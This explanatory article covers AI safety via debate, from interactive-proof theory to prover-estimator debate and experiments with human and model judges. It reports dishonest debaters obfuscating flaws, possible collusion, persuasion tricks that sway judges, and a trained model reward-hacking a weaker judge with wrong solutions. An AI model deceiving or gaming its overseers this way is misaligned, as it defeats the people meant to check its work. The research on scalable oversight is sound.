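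Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that interactive proofs can settle many more questions than those about graphs. His theorem, IP = PSPACE, states that two classes of questions are the same. IP contains the questions that a verifier can settle in polynomial time by questioning a prover with unlimited computing power. Polynomial means growing no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can settle with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps.

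The question of who wins under perfect play in Go, with a limit on the number of turns, is in PSPACE. So in principle an amateur with an ordinary computer could learn the answer from a prover they don't trust, without being able to find the best moves. The prover would still have to do the enormous calculation.

Using this on everyday questions faces a serious obstacle. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that such proofs apply only to tasks with a precise mathematical definition. The theorem fails if the calculation depends on answers from a black box, whose workings nobody can inspect. Human judgement is a black box in this sense, because we can ask a lawyer whether a contract is fair but can't write down the formula the lawyer used.

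### Adding an opponent

A second prover can help with this. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems on a game in which two of them answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which one said the most useful true things. The game is zero-sum because each system tries to maximise its own chance of winning. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

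The example of counting primes shows how a weak judge can check an answer it couldn't work out itself. Suppose Alice claims there are 78,500 primes below a million, when there are really 78,498. She must also say how many are below 500,000. If she gives the correct figure, 41,538, her claim implies 36,962 in the upper half, which is two too many. Bob challenges that half, and Alice has to split it again. A false total always leaves at least one half false, so after 20 halvings Alice is wrong about a single number. The judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime.

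In general, Alice has a winning strategy if she can choose a first statement, then another in response to whatever Bob replies, and so on, so that the judge always ends up agreeing with her. Zermelo studied this structure in chess. Irving and his co-authors proved that for any question in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in the debate gives the right answer.

Irving and colleagues suggest that two systems could debate who wins a Go position by playing it out. The judge would only have to know the rules and count the score. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) makes the same connection between debate and play for two-player zero-sum games in general. But a strong player can win from a lost position, as in odds chess, so the verdict is reliable only if both sides play well enough.

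To trust the verdict, the judge therefore has to assume four things:

- The debaters are really opposed. Two systems that both wanted the judge to believe the same falsehood could agree on it.
- Both are trying to win the verdict, which is uncertain for a trained system, as the CoinRun agents showed.
- Both play close to optimally, so that the honest one finds the flaw in a false argument.
- The judge makes few mistakes about the statements that the debate ends on.

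A verifier in an interactive proof is safe from false claims even without a helpful prover, but the judge in a debate needs an honest and capable debater on whichever side is true, whatever the other debater wants. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) objects that the 2018 debate proposal mentions the zero-sum game without formalising or analysing it. This is a little harsh, since the proposal includes a theorem about optimal play, but Irving and his co-authors could only hope that training would find that play.

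### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano tested the idea in 2020 with human debaters and judges. *Debate update* reports that they fixed several problems with the rules but found one they couldn't fix. A dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. Let *x* be the product of two huge primes, and suppose Alice claims that *x* is prime. Both debaters can run a quick test which shows that *x* has factors but doesn't find them, and nobody knows a fast method that does. Alice divides the numbers below *x* into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of the ten claims is false, but not which one. Whichever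 range he challenges, Alice divides it into ten more. If *x* has 600 digits, Bob will need hundreds of lucky guesses in a row.

In this case, the judge could also run the quick test. The danger arises when only the debaters can tell that something is wrong. The judge will then accept false claims if it rules for Alice whenever Bob fails to find a flaw, and reject true ones if it rules for Bob whenever he insists that a flaw exists.

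The 2018 theorem avoids the problem by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computation, which real systems lack, so Bob could find the factors.

### Doubly-efficient debate

The 2023 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues gives rules under which the honest debater needs only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computation. In the simplest version, Alice writes out her whole argument step by step, Bob points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Alice can't hide a flaw, because Bob can check every step.

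This approach requires that the whole argument exist in a form that a person with enough time could check, and that the debaters be able to produce it. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that this version can be far too long to write out even when an AI's own calculation is short.

Another version allows for disagreement among human raters. Suppose Alice is reviewing studies of caffeine and learning, and leaves one out as flawed. She must state the probability that a human rater would call it flawed, say 3/4. If Bob disputes that probability, the judge asks a group of raters, and Alice wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to 3/4.

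This version requires that small errors in such probabilities don't add up to a large one. If every probability is off by at most 0.01, the chance of a given final answer must change by at most *K* × 0.01, for some modest number *K*. The judge then accepts a true claim at least 3/5 of the time and a false one at most 2/5 of the time. Running 101 separate debates and taking the majority would raise the chance of a correct verdict to about 98%.

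The number of human judgements depends on *K* but not on the length of the argument. With *K* at 1, the constants in the published rules still imply roughly 20 million judgements for one disputed step, so the theorem is evidence about what is possible in principle and not a practical method. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors left open what happens when people are consistently wrong about some questions.

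### Prover-estimator debate

The 2025 rules keep the short debates of 2018. Alice still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but Bob now gives each one a probability instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks one of the smaller claims, says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that claim down in turn. In the last round, human judgement settles the remaining claim. Alice earns points in proportion to Bob's errors, but only when she gets their direction right.

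Suppose one of Alice's ten claims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each claim a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true claim, and Bob's estimate for it is off by only 0.1, so she gains little. If she hides the flaw in the same way in the next round, his estimate will be off by only about 0.01.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about this game:

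- **Soundness:** for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a reply that holds down her average score unless her answers are right. He needs more computation than she does, by a factor that includes 2³*q* (that is, 2 to the power of 3*q*) when each claim has *q* parts. That is 512 for three parts but about a billion for ten.
- **Completeness:** an honest Alice can score well against any Bob if she knows the answers to all the smaller claims and her argument is stable.

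An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cause only a small doubt about its conclusion. Suppose each part has at most a 1% chance of being wrong. If ten parts must all be right, the conclusion could have a 10% chance of being wrong, so the argument's stability number ρ is 10. Now suppose the conclusion is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so ρ is only 4, however many studies there are.

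Soundness doesn't depend on stability. An unstable argument for a true claim will lose, so the rules reject some true claims in order to keep out false ones. A July 2026 revision corrected an error that an earlier definition of stability had caused in the main theorem.

Alice answers correctly more than 95% of the time if she commits to a strategy first, both sides play nearly optimally, her arguments are almost always stable, and she almost always knows the parts. The last two conditions are strict, because with five levels of smaller claims and ρ at 4, "almost always" means on all but about one question in 410,000.

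There may be alternatives to debate. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies efficient proofs for calculations that consult a black box. These proofs would need a single prover instead of two opposed systems.

### Debates before human judges

None of these theorems can show how well real people judge. In 2018, Irving and his co-authors had two programs debate which digit an image showed. The judge was a classifier that could see only the pixels the programs revealed. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

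Debates in words gave less consistent results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises the early experiments. In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debate helped weaker judges when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. The same year, Kenton and colleagues found that without a hidden text, debate did not consistently improve on judges answering the question directly. Some of the gain Khan and colleagues found probably came from debaters quoting the text, since quotes can help a judge who is no better at checking an argument.

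Judges may also trust the system they are meant to check. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. A language model had answered three-quarters of the questions correctly, and people knew that it was usually right. Half of them read its arguments for both answers before talking to it, which is a very short form of debate. They scored 73% and the others 69%, but the difference could easily be chance. Reading both sides did help when the model was wrong, but both groups still scored below the 75% they would have got by accepting every answer.

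Carro and her co-authors tested full debates on little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, where a single AI argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be chance. Debate did improve accuracy, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. Combining judges' votes, weighted by confidence, gave an accuracy of 65.3%. In a larger sample that included judges who later deliberated in groups, the most confident quarter or so were right 75% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all judges.

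A debater can also win votes by style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In some debates, one side used jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or a misleading first impression. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards that side, whether it was right or wrong. The study used only debates whose tricks had swayed at least one language model, so the effect might be smaller in ordinary debates, although training a system to win would also select for tricks that work.

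### Debates before weaker models

Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would like a weaker AI to do the job. The results have varied from one model to another. These are some of the accuracies, rounded to whole percentages:

| Experiment | Judge | Without debate | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recchia and colleagues | People, shown arguments for both sides | 69% | 73% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 41% | 58% |
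| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% |
| Carro and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | 72% | 48% |

The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 may be chance, but the fall for Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, probably isn't.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation. In its experiments, one model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged it. Adding the critic helped in three of five combinations of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised what the critic said. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Five combinations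 are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could test both conditions before relying on a debate.

None of the debaters in these experiments had been trained against the judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, training one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. When they trained it without a critic, it soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, and its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed there. Accuracy reached 77.3% when they trained the model on the correct answers themselves.

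In early runs, though, the critic won almost every debate, whether or not the solution was right, because it had learned to write longer and longer criticisms and the judge favoured length. Kenton and his co-authors corrected this by limiting each criticism to 150 words, which also left the critic less room to explain a real mistake.
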